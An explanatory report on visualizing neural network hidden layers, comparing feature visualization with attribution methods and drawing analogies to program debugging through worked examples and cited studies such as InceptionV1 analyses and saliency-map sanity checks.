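# Visualizing the hidden layers of neural networks to debug and understand their computation

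## What are hidden representations, and what does it mean to visualize them?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "Labrador retriever", through a series of numerical steps called layers. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. For each input, each hidden layer produces a long list of numbers, which the next layer works from. A training procedure, not an engineer, sets these steps from labelled examples, so a network can label photographs accurately even though its engineers have little idea what the numbers in its hidden layers represent.

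Visualizing the hidden layers means turning the numbers they compute, or the patterns that increase those numbers, into pictures or text that a person can read. Researchers do this out of curiosity about what a network has learned, and to find where things go wrong, as a programmer does by looking at the variables of a faulty program.

### Layers, weights and activations

Call the input h_0 and the numbers that layer l produces h_l. A network with L layers then computes

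h_l = f_l(h_(l−1)), for l = 1, 2, ..., L

and its output is h_L. Everything from h_1 to h_(L−1) is a hidden representation: the values the network computes at that layer for that input.

The steps f_l are simple. Rauber, Fadel and colleagues, in *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks*, write each number in a typical layer as a weighted sum over the layer before, cut off at zero:

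a_j = max(0, b_j + Σ_k w_jk · a_k)

Here the a_k are the numbers in the previous layer, the w_jk are weights, and b_j is a constant offset. The number a_j is called an activation, and the part of the network that computes it is called a neuron. Without the cut-off at zero, extra layers would add nothing, because a stack of weighted sums is equivalent to a single weighted sum.

Training sets the weights. It starts from random values, runs labelled examples through the network, measures how far the output is from the correct label, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces that error. The direction comes from a gradient, a list of the rates at which one quantity changes with each of several others. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the gradient by working backwards from the output, one layer at a time. Backpropagation can also compute how fast an activation changes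 with each pixel of the input while the weights stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) bases two early visualization methods on this gradient.

### The block of numbers inside InceptionV1

Many of the published examples come from a single image classifier. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced it as GoogLeNet, but later researchers mostly call it InceptionV1. It won the classification task in the 2014 ImageNet challenge, a yearly object-recognition contest. The contest drew more than fifty institutions, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). Its training set has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The classes include animals, plants, foods, tools and places, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*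 (2024).

InceptionV1 is small and old by today's standards, but researchers kept using it, partly because its neurons "seem unusually semantically meaningful". Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018) gave this reason for choosing it in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. Pictures from InceptionV1 therefore probably make visualization methods look somewhat better than they are.

An image network runs the same set of detectors at every position of the image (this is what "convolutional" means), so the hidden representation at one layer is a rectangular block of activations, with two axes for position and one for the detector. The activations of one detector across all positions are called a channel. In the layer called mixed4a, the block measures 14 × 14 × 512, so a single photograph produces 512 activations at each of 196 positions, or 100,352 in total. The 512 activations at one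 position are everything the layer computed about one patch of the photograph. Each channel is a coarse map of where its detector responded.

The sizes below follow from the description that Szegedy and colleagues give of the network.

| Stage | Positions | Channels | Numbers per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 | 3 (red, green, blue) | 150,528 |
| mixed3a | 28 × 28 | 256 | 200,704 |
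| mixed4a | 14 × 14 | 512 | 100,352 |
| mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 50,176 |
| Output | – | 1,000 classes | 1,000 |

The grid gets coarser and the number of channels grows towards the output, so later layers carry more detail about what is in the image and less about where it is. The nine blocks from mixed3a to mixed5b have 5,488 channels in total and produce about 1.2 million activations for each photograph.

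A "unit" is a single neuron or, in an image network, a whole channel. Channels are the usual choice because a channel that detects fur responds to it anywhere in the image, and because, as the textbook chapter *Learned Features* points out, visualizing millions of neurons individually would take too long. If we treat the 512 activations at a position as a point in a 512-dimensional space, any weighted combination of units is a direction in that space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear, and it may be represented by a single unit or by a direction.

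### Why the ends are readable and the middle is not

People decide what an image classifier's inputs and outputs mean before training it. The inputs are the colour values of pixels, which a screen can display, and each output is the probability of a named class. Training compares only the outputs with the labels, so the hidden activations can take any values that produce the right output, and nobody names them. An engineer who inspects the hidden layer mixed4a might find that channel 11 has the value 3.2 in the seventh row and fourth column. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) describes lists of such values as "just vectors of unitless numbers".

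The first hidden layer is easier to interpret than later ones. Its weights multiply pixel colours, so one can display them as small colour patches and see which pattern each detector matches. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, observed that most visualization had stopped at this layer for that reason. From the second layer on, the weights multiply the previous layer's activations, so they are as hard to interpret as those activations.

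InceptionV1 has 22 layers with weights. Someone who understands only its input, output and first layer can't explain the roughly twenty layers in between, which do most of the computation. Anyone with a copy of the network's roughly 6.8 million weights (the sum of the layer-by-layer counts in the original paper) can reproduce its arithmetic exactly without learning why it classified a photograph of a dog as a dog. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) remark in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* that researchers had long treated the inner units as a black box, which made "hidden layers" a fitting name. Zeiler and Fergus complained that without a clear understanding of how and why these models work, improving them came down to trial and error.

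### A unit, a representation, a whole dataset

We can ask what channel 11 of the layer mixed4a responds to in general, rather than in one particular photograph. One way to find out is to search a collection for dataset examples, which are real images that activate the channel strongly. Another is activation maximization, which makes an image from scratch by adjusting its pixels until the activation is as high as possible. Simonyan and colleagues made such images for the output classes and pointed out that the result depicts the network's general notion of the class and is not specific to any one image. Even when the picture is clear, the unit may not have a single meaning, because some units are polysemantic and respond to several unrelated things.

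Inversion shows what a layer such as mixed4a retains about one photograph, using all of the layer's activations at once. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, treat the network up to some layer as a function Φ. They feed in a photograph x_0, keep only the numbers Φ(x_0), and search for images that produce nearly the same numbers. The search usually has many answers, and whatever varies among these reconstructions is information the layer has discarded. From the 1,000 numbers just before the final probabilities of an ImageNet classifier, they obtained five reconstructions of one photograph that are practically equivalent to the network. They also found that several layers retain photographically accurate information. What the reconstructions have in common is slightly weaker evidence of what a layer retains, because the search also favours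 natural-looking images and some of the shared detail may come from that preference.

Mahendran and Vedaldi later put both procedures into one formula in which only the target changes (*Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, 2015). To visualize unit i, they search for an image x that makes the single number Φ_i(x) large. To visualize a representation, they search for an image that makes the distance ‖Φ(x) − Φ(x_0)‖² small. This distance is computed over every number in the layer, including the zeros.

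The two kinds of picture are easy to confuse. A channel's picture may show floppy ears even though the channel's activation is zero for the photograph under study. If a photograph reconstructed from a layer's activations still has its ears, the layer has kept that information, but the reconstruction doesn't show which channels carry it or whether later layers use it.

Visualizations can also show how a layer arranges a whole collection of images, instead of focusing on a single unit or image. Rauber and colleagues recorded a layer's activations for 2,000 test images and projected each image's activations to a point in a plane, so that images with similar activations land near each other. They scored each plot by the share of a point's six nearest neighbours that belong to the same class. For photographs of house-number digits and a network with four hidden layers, the score rose from 52.78%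 in the first hidden layer to 67% in the last, which means that different digits were better separated in the last layer.

Much of the order in a tidy plot can come from the data rather than from training, and reducing a thousand dimensions to two can distort the rest. On MNIST, an easier set of handwritten digits, the last hidden layer scored 83.78% before training, compared with 89.12% for the raw pixels and 98.36% for the trained network. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* introduced the activation atlas, which adds pictures to show what the regions of the map stand for. It takes activations from a million images, lays them out in a plane, averages the ones that land close together and draws a picture for each average.

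### Attribution, and a muddle over names

Attribution scores how much each part of one input contributed to one output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define it for a network F, an input x = (x_1, ..., x_n) and a baseline x′, which stands for the absence of any signal and for image networks can be a black image. An attribution is then a list (a_1, ..., a_n) in which a_i is the contribution of x_i to the prediction F(x), relative to the baseline. The simplest recipe is gradient times input:

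a_i = x_i · ∂F/∂x_i

This would be exact if F were a weighted sum, since each a_i would be a weight times its input. For a real network, *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as a first-order approximation to the effect of setting the input to zero. The approximation fails where the network's response has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example F(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x is assigned no contribution to the output, even though it is the only input.

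Integrated gradients fixes this by averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplying each input's average by the change in that input: a_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα, with α running from 0 to 1. The scores then add up to exactly F(x) − F(x′). In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second, so its average is 1/2 and x gets the full score of 1.

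A saliency map is an attribution drawn as a heatmap over the image. Simonyan and colleagues made theirs from the size of the gradient, without multiplying it by the input. Multiplying the gradient by the input also works for hidden units, with the unit's activation in place of the pixel value. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses this method to estimate how much a floppy-ear detector contributed to the label "Labrador retriever". A channel's score is of little use, though, until somebody has found out what the channel responds to.

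Early papers did not separate feature visualization from attribution. Simonyan and colleagues called both their class images and their saliency maps "visualisation". Zeiler and Fergus used the heading "Feature Visualization" for pictures that combine the two. For each channel, they found the nine images that activated it most strongly, which is feature visualization in the present sense. They then traced the activation in each image back to the pixels responsible, which is attribution. The images for one channel in the fifth layer seemed to have little in common until the tracing highlighted the grass in their backgrounds. In 2016, the taxonomy by Grün and colleagues still listed under feature visualization a method that covers parts of an image and measures how much the activations change.

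Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, distinguished feature visualization from attribution, noting that attribution had also been called "feature visualization". This report uses their distinction but widens feature visualization slightly to include inversion. Feature visualization means making or finding inputs that show what a unit, direction or layer responds to or what information it holds. Attribution means scoring how much each part of one input, or each hidden unit, contributed to one output.

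## In what sense is looking at hidden layers like tracing a program?

Programmers find faults by looking at the values a program computes on the way to its output. Zeller's *Scientific Debugging* gives the example of a short program that should sort the numbers a user types. For 11 and 14, it prints 0 and 11. The programmer first suspects the sorting function. If that function is at fault, it must be receiving the right data, the list [11, 14] and the length 2. Pausing the program as the function starts shows the list [11, 14, 0] and the length 3. The data is already wrong, so the programmer looks earlier and finds that the length comes from a count that includes the program's own name. After the programmer subtracts one from the count, the program prints 11 and 14.

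A trace is a record of such intermediate values. *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* (Zeller, 2003) describes how a defect in the code produces a wrong value, which makes later steps compute more wrong values until one reaches the output, where a user can see it. The trace helps locate the defect by showing where a step first produces a wrong value from correct ones. A later step can also mask a wrong value, so a correct output doesn't prove that all the earlier values were correct.

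Finding a wrong value doesn't prove that it caused the failure. Zeller defines a cause as an event without which the effect would not have occurred, so the programmer has to change the value, rerun the program and see whether the failure goes away. The equivalent test on a neural network, called an intervention, is to change a hidden value and rerun the rest of the network to see what effect it has.

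### The same steps on a network

*Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares neural networks with computer programs in a table. The trained weights correspond to a compiled program, a file of machine instructions without the source code. The architecture, or arrangement of layers, corresponds to the processor that runs the instructions. The activations correspond to the program's memory, and a unit or a direction corresponds to a variable. Each step in debugging a program therefore has a counterpart in a neural network.

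| Debugging a program | The same step on a network | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the failure | Run the same input through the same weights | Easy |
| Inspect intermediate values | Record the activations at each layer | Easy, but the values have no names |
| Find the first wrong value | Find the earliest activations that are wrong | Requires knowing what the right ones would be |
| Change it and rerun | Intervene on an activation | Easy to do, harder to choose the new value |
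| Repair the code | Change the weights, or the training data | There is no line of code to correct |

The main obstacle to tracing a network like a program is that its activations, unlike a program's variables, have no names. The amount of data matters less. Zeller shows a single state of a C compiler that contains 42,991 variables, and a run of such a program passes through millions or billions of states. InceptionV1 produces only about 1.2 million activations for a photograph.

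Engineers already have tools for the mechanical steps. *TensorFlow Debugger* (Cai, Breck and colleagues, 2016) presented tfdbg, a debugger for Google's neural network library TensorFlow. An ordinary call to TensorFlow returned only the final result. With tfdbg, an engineer can pause at any operation, read the numbers it has produced, overwrite them and continue, so the tool supports both tracing and intervention. It can also stop at the first operation whose output contains an infinity or a NaN ("not a number", the result of a calculation such as zero divided by zero). This check works because an infinity is almost always a mistake, whatever the number stands for. Most faults in a trained network are less obvious. If tfdbg shows that channel 11 of mixed4a has the value 3.2, the engineer can't tell whether that is right without knowing what the channel detects.

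Olah writes that working out what the units represent is arguably the central task in reverse engineering a network. A statement such as y = x + 5 means nothing to someone who doesn't know what x and y are. Similarly, a weight sets how strongly one activation affects another, so understanding it requires knowing what both activations represent. People who reverse engineer ordinary software have to divide the memory into separate variables and then work out what each one holds. Dividing the memory is often easy, because most bytes hold a single thing. Olah sees something similar in many network layers, where the cut-off at zero applies to each unit separately, which makes training more likely to give a feature its own unit.

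Finding these names would be very useful, because nobody can test a network on every possible photograph. Programmers can't test a program on every possible input either, but they can read its code, which is a finite description of what the program does for all of them. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does, and people could use them in the same way if they learned to read them.

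In *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) compares a network's weights to code and calls the pictures from feature visualization "just variable names". For example, a car-detecting unit in InceptionV1 has weights that make it respond when units in the previous layer detect windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The weights are a grid of numbers, but pictures next to the units let a reader read these numbers like a definition of a car. Olah does not treat the picture as decisive evidence of what a unit does. Someone who doubts it can check the units that feed into it, and so on back to the input if necessary.

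### A fault in a network with two hidden units

A very small network shows what a trace can add to an attribution. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and two hidden units. With relu(z) as shorthand for max(0, z), it computes

h1 = relu(x1 + x2)

h2 = relu(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The network computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one input is on and 0 otherwise. XOR is a common teaching example because no linear model can compute it, as Ma (2025) explains in *Deep Learning Book 6.1*. The hidden units are easy to name here, since h1 is the number of inputs that are on and h2 is the number that are on beyond the first.

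Suppose an engineer copies the network but enters the bias of h2 as 0 instead of −1. Both hidden units then compute relu(x1 + x2). The values of h1 stay the same, and the others change as follows.

| Input | h1 | h2, correct | y, correct | h2, faulty | y, faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

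At (1, 1), the output is −2 instead of 0. The trace shows h1 = 2, which is correct because two inputs are on. It also shows h2 = 2, which should be 1 because only one input is on beyond the first. Since the inputs to h2 are correct, the fault must be in its own weights or bias. The bias must be wrong, because if it were still −1, no pair of weights could make h2 exactly 1 too high in all three of the lower rows. The wrong bias doesn't change the output at (0, 0), so an engineer who tested only that input would miss it.

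To confirm the diagnosis, the engineer can set h2 back to 1 at the input (1, 1) and recompute the output, which gives 2 − 2·1 = 0. But setting h1 to 4 would also bring the output back to 0, even though nothing is wrong with h1. An intervention shows that the output depends on a value, but the engineer still has to know what the value should have been. Zeller likewise notes that experiments on a program can establish that something is a cause, but whether it is also an error depends on what counts as correct.

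Attribution to the inputs gives less information here. At (1, 1), both hidden units are active in both networks, so the gradient of y with respect to each input is 1 − 2 = −1. Gradient times input is therefore (−1, −1) for both the correct and the faulty network, and does not reveal the fault.

Integrated gradients does better. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the correct network has a gradient of 1 for each input over the first half, where only h1 is active, and −1 over the second half. The average is 0, so the scores are (0, 0). In the faulty network, the gradient is −1 along the whole line, so the scores are (−1, −1). These scores reflect the fault because they add up to the wrong output of −2. But they divide that output equally between two correct inputs and give no information about h2.

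This follows from implementation invariance, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues require of attribution methods. If two networks give the same output for every input, their attributions must also be the same. Suppose the engineer had entered the bias of h2 correctly but used −1 and 0 as the output weights, instead of 1 and −2. The output would be −h1, as in the network with the wrong bias, so integrated gradients gives the same attributions for both faults. A trace distinguishes them because, with the wrong output weights, the hidden values at the input (1, 1) are correct (h1 = 2 and h2 = 1), which shows that the fault comes after them.

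Attribution to hidden units, by contrast, identifies the faulty unit here. If we multiply each activation by its gradient at (1, 1), h2's contribution changes from −2 to −4, while h1's stays at 2. But this method already uses the activations in the trace, and someone still has to recognize that −4 is wrong.

### The Game of Life experiment

The example is easy because we know what the hidden values should be. For a trained network, we have to find that out independently. We can do so with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are on or off, where a fixed rule determines each state of the grid from the one before.

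In *Visualizing Neural Network Imagination*, Wichers, Tao and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict the grid several steps ahead from its first state, without training data for the states in between. In each network, an encoder turns the grid into a hidden representation, a block of layers runs once per step with the same weights each time, and a decoder turns the last hidden representation into a grid. After training, Wichers and colleagues also fed the hidden representations from the intermediate steps into the decoder. If the network works through the game one step at a time, the resulting pictures should match the true intermediate states.

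Two other techniques are meant to make the hidden representations easier to read. The first adds a training term, the autoencoder loss, that rewards the encoder and decoder for reproducing the first grid when joined directly. This encourages the network to keep its hidden representations in a form the decoder can read. The second retrains only the decoder so that its pictures look like real Game of Life states, without specifying which state is correct.

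To score a picture, each pixel is converted to 0 or 1, and the picture matches a true intermediate state if at least 95% of the pixels agree. A match earns one point, or half a point if another picture has already matched the same state. When the network has as many steps as the game, the score is the total divided by the number of intermediate states. The table gives average scores over runs in which the network had learned to predict the final state. For each run, Wichers and colleagues took the better of the scores with and without the retrained decoder.

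| Steps | Version of the network | Runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Shared weights and autoencoder loss | 6 | 1.00 |
| 3 | Shared weights and autoencoder loss | 42 | 0.99 |
| 4 | Shared weights and autoencoder loss | 33 | 0.93 |
| 3 | No autoencoder loss | 22 | 0.56 |
| 3 | No shared weights | 20 | 0.40 |

The top three rows are good evidence that a trained network can hold the intermediate states of a process, in order to predict its final state, without ever seeing them in training. The order of learning also supports this. In fifteen networks with three steps, predictions of the state after one step reached 98% accuracy an average of 5,533 training steps before predictions of the final state did. Predictions of the state after two steps reached it an average of 2,773 training steps before. This evidence is only observational, because Wichers and colleagues did not change an intermediate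 state to check whether the final prediction changed with it.

The bottom two rows are probably more relevant to ordinary networks. An image classifier such as InceptionV1 has different weights in every layer, and nothing in its training encourages one layer to use the same format as another. Without shared weights, the score was only 0.11 before Wichers and colleagues retrained the decoder. Scores also dropped when the network's steps didn't match the game's, to 0.74 for networks that had to cover three steps of the game in two of their own steps. The method did not work on a larger network trained on chess, but they give no details of the attempt, so it's hard to know what to conclude from that failure. The logit lens applies a similar idea to language models, decoding their intermediate layers with the part of the model that normally produces the output.

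### Where the comparison breaks down

Looking at hidden layers is most like tracing a program when the network began as a program. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) studied networks whose weights a language model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had written directly, without training. One of them plays a version of the video game Breakout, and only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. Two language models independently translated this network back into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. The translations also recovered the variables. Two units track which way the ball is moving, and four predict the column where it will land.

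The two models did this from the weights and the rules of the game, without running the network. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes work from weights alone as "closer to reading a program than to observing a computation". Programmers read code and also watch it run, and a network that somebody has designed as a program is suited to both methods.

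Trained networks were harder to read. A Breakout network trained in the usual way uses nearly all of its weights, and most of them are small. Goworek and colleagues also trained networks on three games of their own and showed the weights to Astra. Astra worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked, for example that the player hits a mole by standing still. The two tests are not quite comparable, since the models that translated the Breakout network knew the rules and could analyse its weights with Python, while Astra had neither advantage in this test. But the contrast fits Olah's point about ordinary software. A programmer writes source code and then compiles it, whereas training goes straight from an objective to the weights, so there was never source code to recover.

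There may not be a single correct set of names either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each on XOR, the function from the worked example. They found 85 parts of the network that each compute XOR on their own. Each part had, on average, about 536 interpretations that assign every unit a logic gate, such as AND or OR, and are consistent with the units' activations.

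Interventions did not settle which algorithm the network runs. The usual test takes a hidden value from a run on one input, inserts it into a run on another, and checks whether the output changes as the proposed algorithm predicts. In the worked example, h2 is 0 at the input (1, 0). If we insert that 0 into the run on (1, 1), the output becomes 2. The description "inputs on, minus twice the number beyond the first" gives the same result when we set its second number to 0. Méloux and colleagues tested two different XOR algorithms on their trained network and found 159 ways of matching them to its units that passed perfectly, including at least one for each algorithm.

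It isn't clear how far this applies to a unit that seems to detect floppy ears. Many readings can fit XOR because it has only four possible inputs, while researchers can check a floppy-ear detector against thousands of photographs. Training the small networks on several functions at once reduced the number of valid readings, but wider networks had more of them. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a network that tells handwritten zeros from ones. They suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique, as long as it predicts what the network does and how it reacts to changes. Such an explanation may be enough for somebody repairing a fault.

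The lack of a specification is a more serious problem for debugging. A programmer can say what a variable should hold at a given line, as in the sorting example, where the length should have been 2. Training specifies only the network's output. Zeller writes that without a formal specification "there are no errors, only surprises", which describes most hidden layers quite well. If a floppy-ear channel is inactive on a misclassified photograph of a Labrador, an engineer can compare its activity on photographs that the network classified correctly. A difference may be the fault, or the dog's ears may be out of view. A second network trained on the same data can't serve as a reference, because training starts from random values and channel 11 in one network may be unrelated to channel 11 in the other.

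Skip connections make it harder to say which step came first. In many newer networks, a layer adds its result to what it received instead of replacing it:

h_l = h_(l−1) + f_l(h_(l−1))

Layer 20 can therefore use something that layer 3 added, even if the layers in between did nothing with it. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are built this way throughout, and the number of possible routes through them grows quickly with each layer. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates small transformers into programs in which each route has its own variable. With 12 attention heads per layer (the components that move information between positions in a text), this construction gives 27 variables after the first layer, 352 after the second and 4,577 after the third.

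Huang and colleagues then used interventions to remove parts of these programs, and counted the result as faithful if it still matched the network's answers on at least 90% of inputs. For networks that could handle longer inputs than they had seen in training, this often left a short, readable program. The method failed for networks that couldn't, and Huang and colleagues suspect that those networks don't work in a program-like way. If so, whether a trace makes sense depends partly on how well the network has learned its task, and a network that needs debugging may be one of the harder ones to trace.

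Finally, a program keeps a variable in one place in memory, while a network may spread a feature over many units and use each unit for several features. A single wrong feature may then appear in the trace as slight changes in many activations. For this reason, Olah regards polysemantic units, those that serve several features, as a serious obstacle. Researchers have tried to get around them with sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to represent a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. Cammarata disputes the diagnosis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), proposing as a working hypothesis that InceptionV1's late layers were unreadable mostly because of its architecture and weak tools, and that 99% to 100% of the units in the last layer become easy to interpret after ordinary improvements to the design.

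A tool can also describe activations without anyone naming the units first. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe a list of activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from that description, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward true descriptions.

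Two of the main research teams have stepped back from trying to recover a network's whole program. Google DeepMind's team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems it could solve directly. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to break networks down completely into interpretable components. It now gives priority to work that could improve safety within about 18 months, including finding the causes of particular cases of unwanted behaviour. Finding those causes is closer to using a debugger, since a programmer can usually fix one failure without understanding the whole program.

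## Which user goals does visualization serve better than attribution, and which worse?

Attribution and feature visualization differ mainly in how many inputs their results cover, which matters to an engineer choosing a method to explain a single failure. A saliency map for a photograph of a dog describes only that photograph. If the visualizations for a channel all show floppy ears, they support the claim that the channel responds to floppy ears in any photograph the network might process. Attribution also usually assigns scores to pixels or words, whereas visualization describes the network's own units and layers.

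*Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) sorts the users of visualization tools into developers, people who apply existing networks, and non-experts. The table lists typical questions, including some from people affected by a network's decisions.

| User | Question | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | What does this layer compute? | Visualization |
| Engineer whose network confuses two dog breeds | At which layer does the difference between them disappear? | Visualization (inversion) |
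| Tester of a driving system | What else might the network take for a traffic light? | Visualization |
| Engineer with two versions of a network | What has one learned that the other hasn't? | Visualization |
| Designer of a network | Does this layer need more channels? | Visualization |
| Engineer with one misclassified photograph | Which part of it led to the wrong label? | Attribution |
| Radiologist | Did this diagnosis come from the bone or from a tag on the film? | Attribution |
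| Patient | Why did the system flag my scan? | Attribution |
| Auditor | Has the network learned a shortcut that nobody has thought of? | Both |

### Questions about the network

A researcher who wants to know what mixed4a computes needs a description that holds across images. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, point out that people have to go through saliency maps picture by picture before they can conclude anything about a whole class. If the ears are brighter in one cat's map than in another's, it isn't clear how much ears matter to the label "cat". Fel, Hervier and colleagues (2022), in *Xplique A Deep Learning Explainability Toolbox*, built a software library that includes both attribution and feature visualization. They see feature visualization as a way to study the whole model, which attribution doesn't do, but they add that it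 leaves the interpretation to the user.

Visualization can show where a network loses information. Suppose two dog breeds differ only in coat colour, and an engineer reconstructs a photograph from each layer in turn. If the reconstructions from one layer all show the same colour and those from the next layer don't, the second layer has discarded it. A saliency map would probably highlight the dog whether the network lost the colour early or kept it and then didn't use it, so the map would not distinguish these faults. Attribution to the inputs had the same weakness in the network with two hidden units, where it gave identical scores for two faults in different places.

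Errors on inputs that nobody has collected are harder to find with attribution. *iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) gives the example of Tesla's Autopilot, which mistook the moon for a traffic light. The paper mentions two popular attribution methods, LIME, which fits a simple function to the network's behaviour around one input, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which uses special rules to pass scores back from the output. Either could have exposed the problem beforehand only if the test images had included the moon.

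Dataset examples have the same limitation, since they come from an existing collection. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, note that many images that would activate a unit may not be in the collection. Activation maximization therefore has the advantage, because it doesn't need a collection and can work even for an auditor who has the network but not its training data.

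*Feature Visualization* has an example of the kind of prediction this allows. A first picture for one channel in mixed4a suggested the top of a dog's head. A more varied set of pictures suggested fur, and the dataset examples included a spoon with a similar texture and colour. A tester could have guessed from the varied pictures that some objects without fur would activate the channel. Spinner and colleagues don't test whether pictures of Tesla's traffic-light detector would have made anyone think of the moon.

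Comparing networks was the most pressing need of the three developers whom Spinner and colleagues interviewed. All three kept track of their models with improvised systems, often just file names, folders and scripts. Hohman and colleagues describe tools that compare architectures by reconstructing images from each layer, and others that compare snapshots of one network during training. Pictures of units are easier to compare between snapshots than between separately trained networks, because channel 11 is still the same channel in a later snapshot. Attribution can also compare two networks, but only on the photographs that somebody tries.

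Spinner and colleagues argue that developers choosing an architecture usually can't trace an error found by attribution back to a flaw in the design. For example, a map that highlights the wrong part of a photograph doesn't suggest adding a layer. DeepEyes, a tool included in the survey by Hohman and colleagues, monitors a network during training and helps developers find layers that contribute nothing, detectors that have degenerated, and patterns that no detector picks up, which suggest that a layer needs more detectors. However, some developers interviewed for *iNNspector* had no interest in weights or activations, while others relied on them, for example to find bottlenecks.

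### Questions about one decision

Attribution is a better starting point than visualization for finding out why a network misclassified a single photograph. InceptionV1 has thousands of channels to visualize, and most may have had no effect on the classification. The plain gradient, an attribution method, scores every pixel in one backward pass. If a Labrador is labelled "tennis ball" and the gradient map is brightest on a ball in the corner, the engineer has a plausible explanation within seconds and can test it by cropping out the ball.

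Attribution is also better than visualization for a radiologist checking one diagnosis, because it concerns the image being diagnosed, though highlighted pixels often don't explain what the radiologist needs to know. If the attribution map highlights a hospital's tag on the X-ray, that alone is a reason to distrust the result. A map that highlights the bone is less informative, because it doesn't show what about the bone mattered. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) argues that radiologists need to know whether a diagnosis depends on clinically relevant features, "not which pixels activate".

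The person affected by a decision usually knows their own case and nothing about hidden layers. A patient can look at the region that attribution marks on their own scan, but a picture of what channel 300 responds to would mean very little to them. If the patient wants to know what would have changed the outcome, a better answer is a counterfactual, the smallest change to the input that would have produced a different result. Like attribution, it is specific to one case.

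### What practitioners use for debugging

Debugging belongs to more than one of these categories, since it often starts with one bad decision and ends with a change to the network. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Debugging was a goal for 18 of them, understanding patterns in data for 20, increasing trust for 20, and complying with regulations for only 3. Attribution was the most common choice, used by 24 respondents, who named 16 different techniques between them.

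Most respondents didn't choose a method because of evidence that it works. Eighteen cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 16 cited popularity, and 10 cited rigorous research. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight had either not checked whether it was faithful to the network or assumed it was. About three quarters still found the methods moderately or significantly helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who had good experiences may have been more likely to respond, and that other researchers have seen practitioners praise explanations they misunderstood.

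*Trustworthy AI in practice* (2024) also reports that practitioners most wanted tools that explain a model after training, although few used the existing ones. Earlier research summarized in *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026) found that engineers use explanation tools mainly for debugging and development, and that even among engineers the right kind of explanation depends on background and task. So attribution is the usual debugging aid in practice, and it matters a good deal whether it helps.

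### Three tests of attribution

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) started from the modest requirement that a saliency map meant to help debug a network should change when the network changes. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, a successor of InceptionV1, with random ones in 17 stages, from the output back to the input, and compared the new maps with the originals at each stage. In a second test, on smaller networks, they shuffled the training labels, trained until the networks had memorized over 95% of them, and compared the maps with those from networks trained on the true labels.

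Maps from the plain gradient passed both tests, as did maps from Grad-CAM, a method that scores positions in the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works backwards through the units, failed. Its maps for Inception v3 did not change even when all the weights were random, so an engineer would see the same map whether or not the network had learned anything.

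When integrated gradients scores kept their signs, their ranking stopped resembling the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the outline of the bird in the test photograph was still visible several stages of randomization later. The method multiplies the gradient by the input, so the input's shape appears in the result whatever the gradient is.

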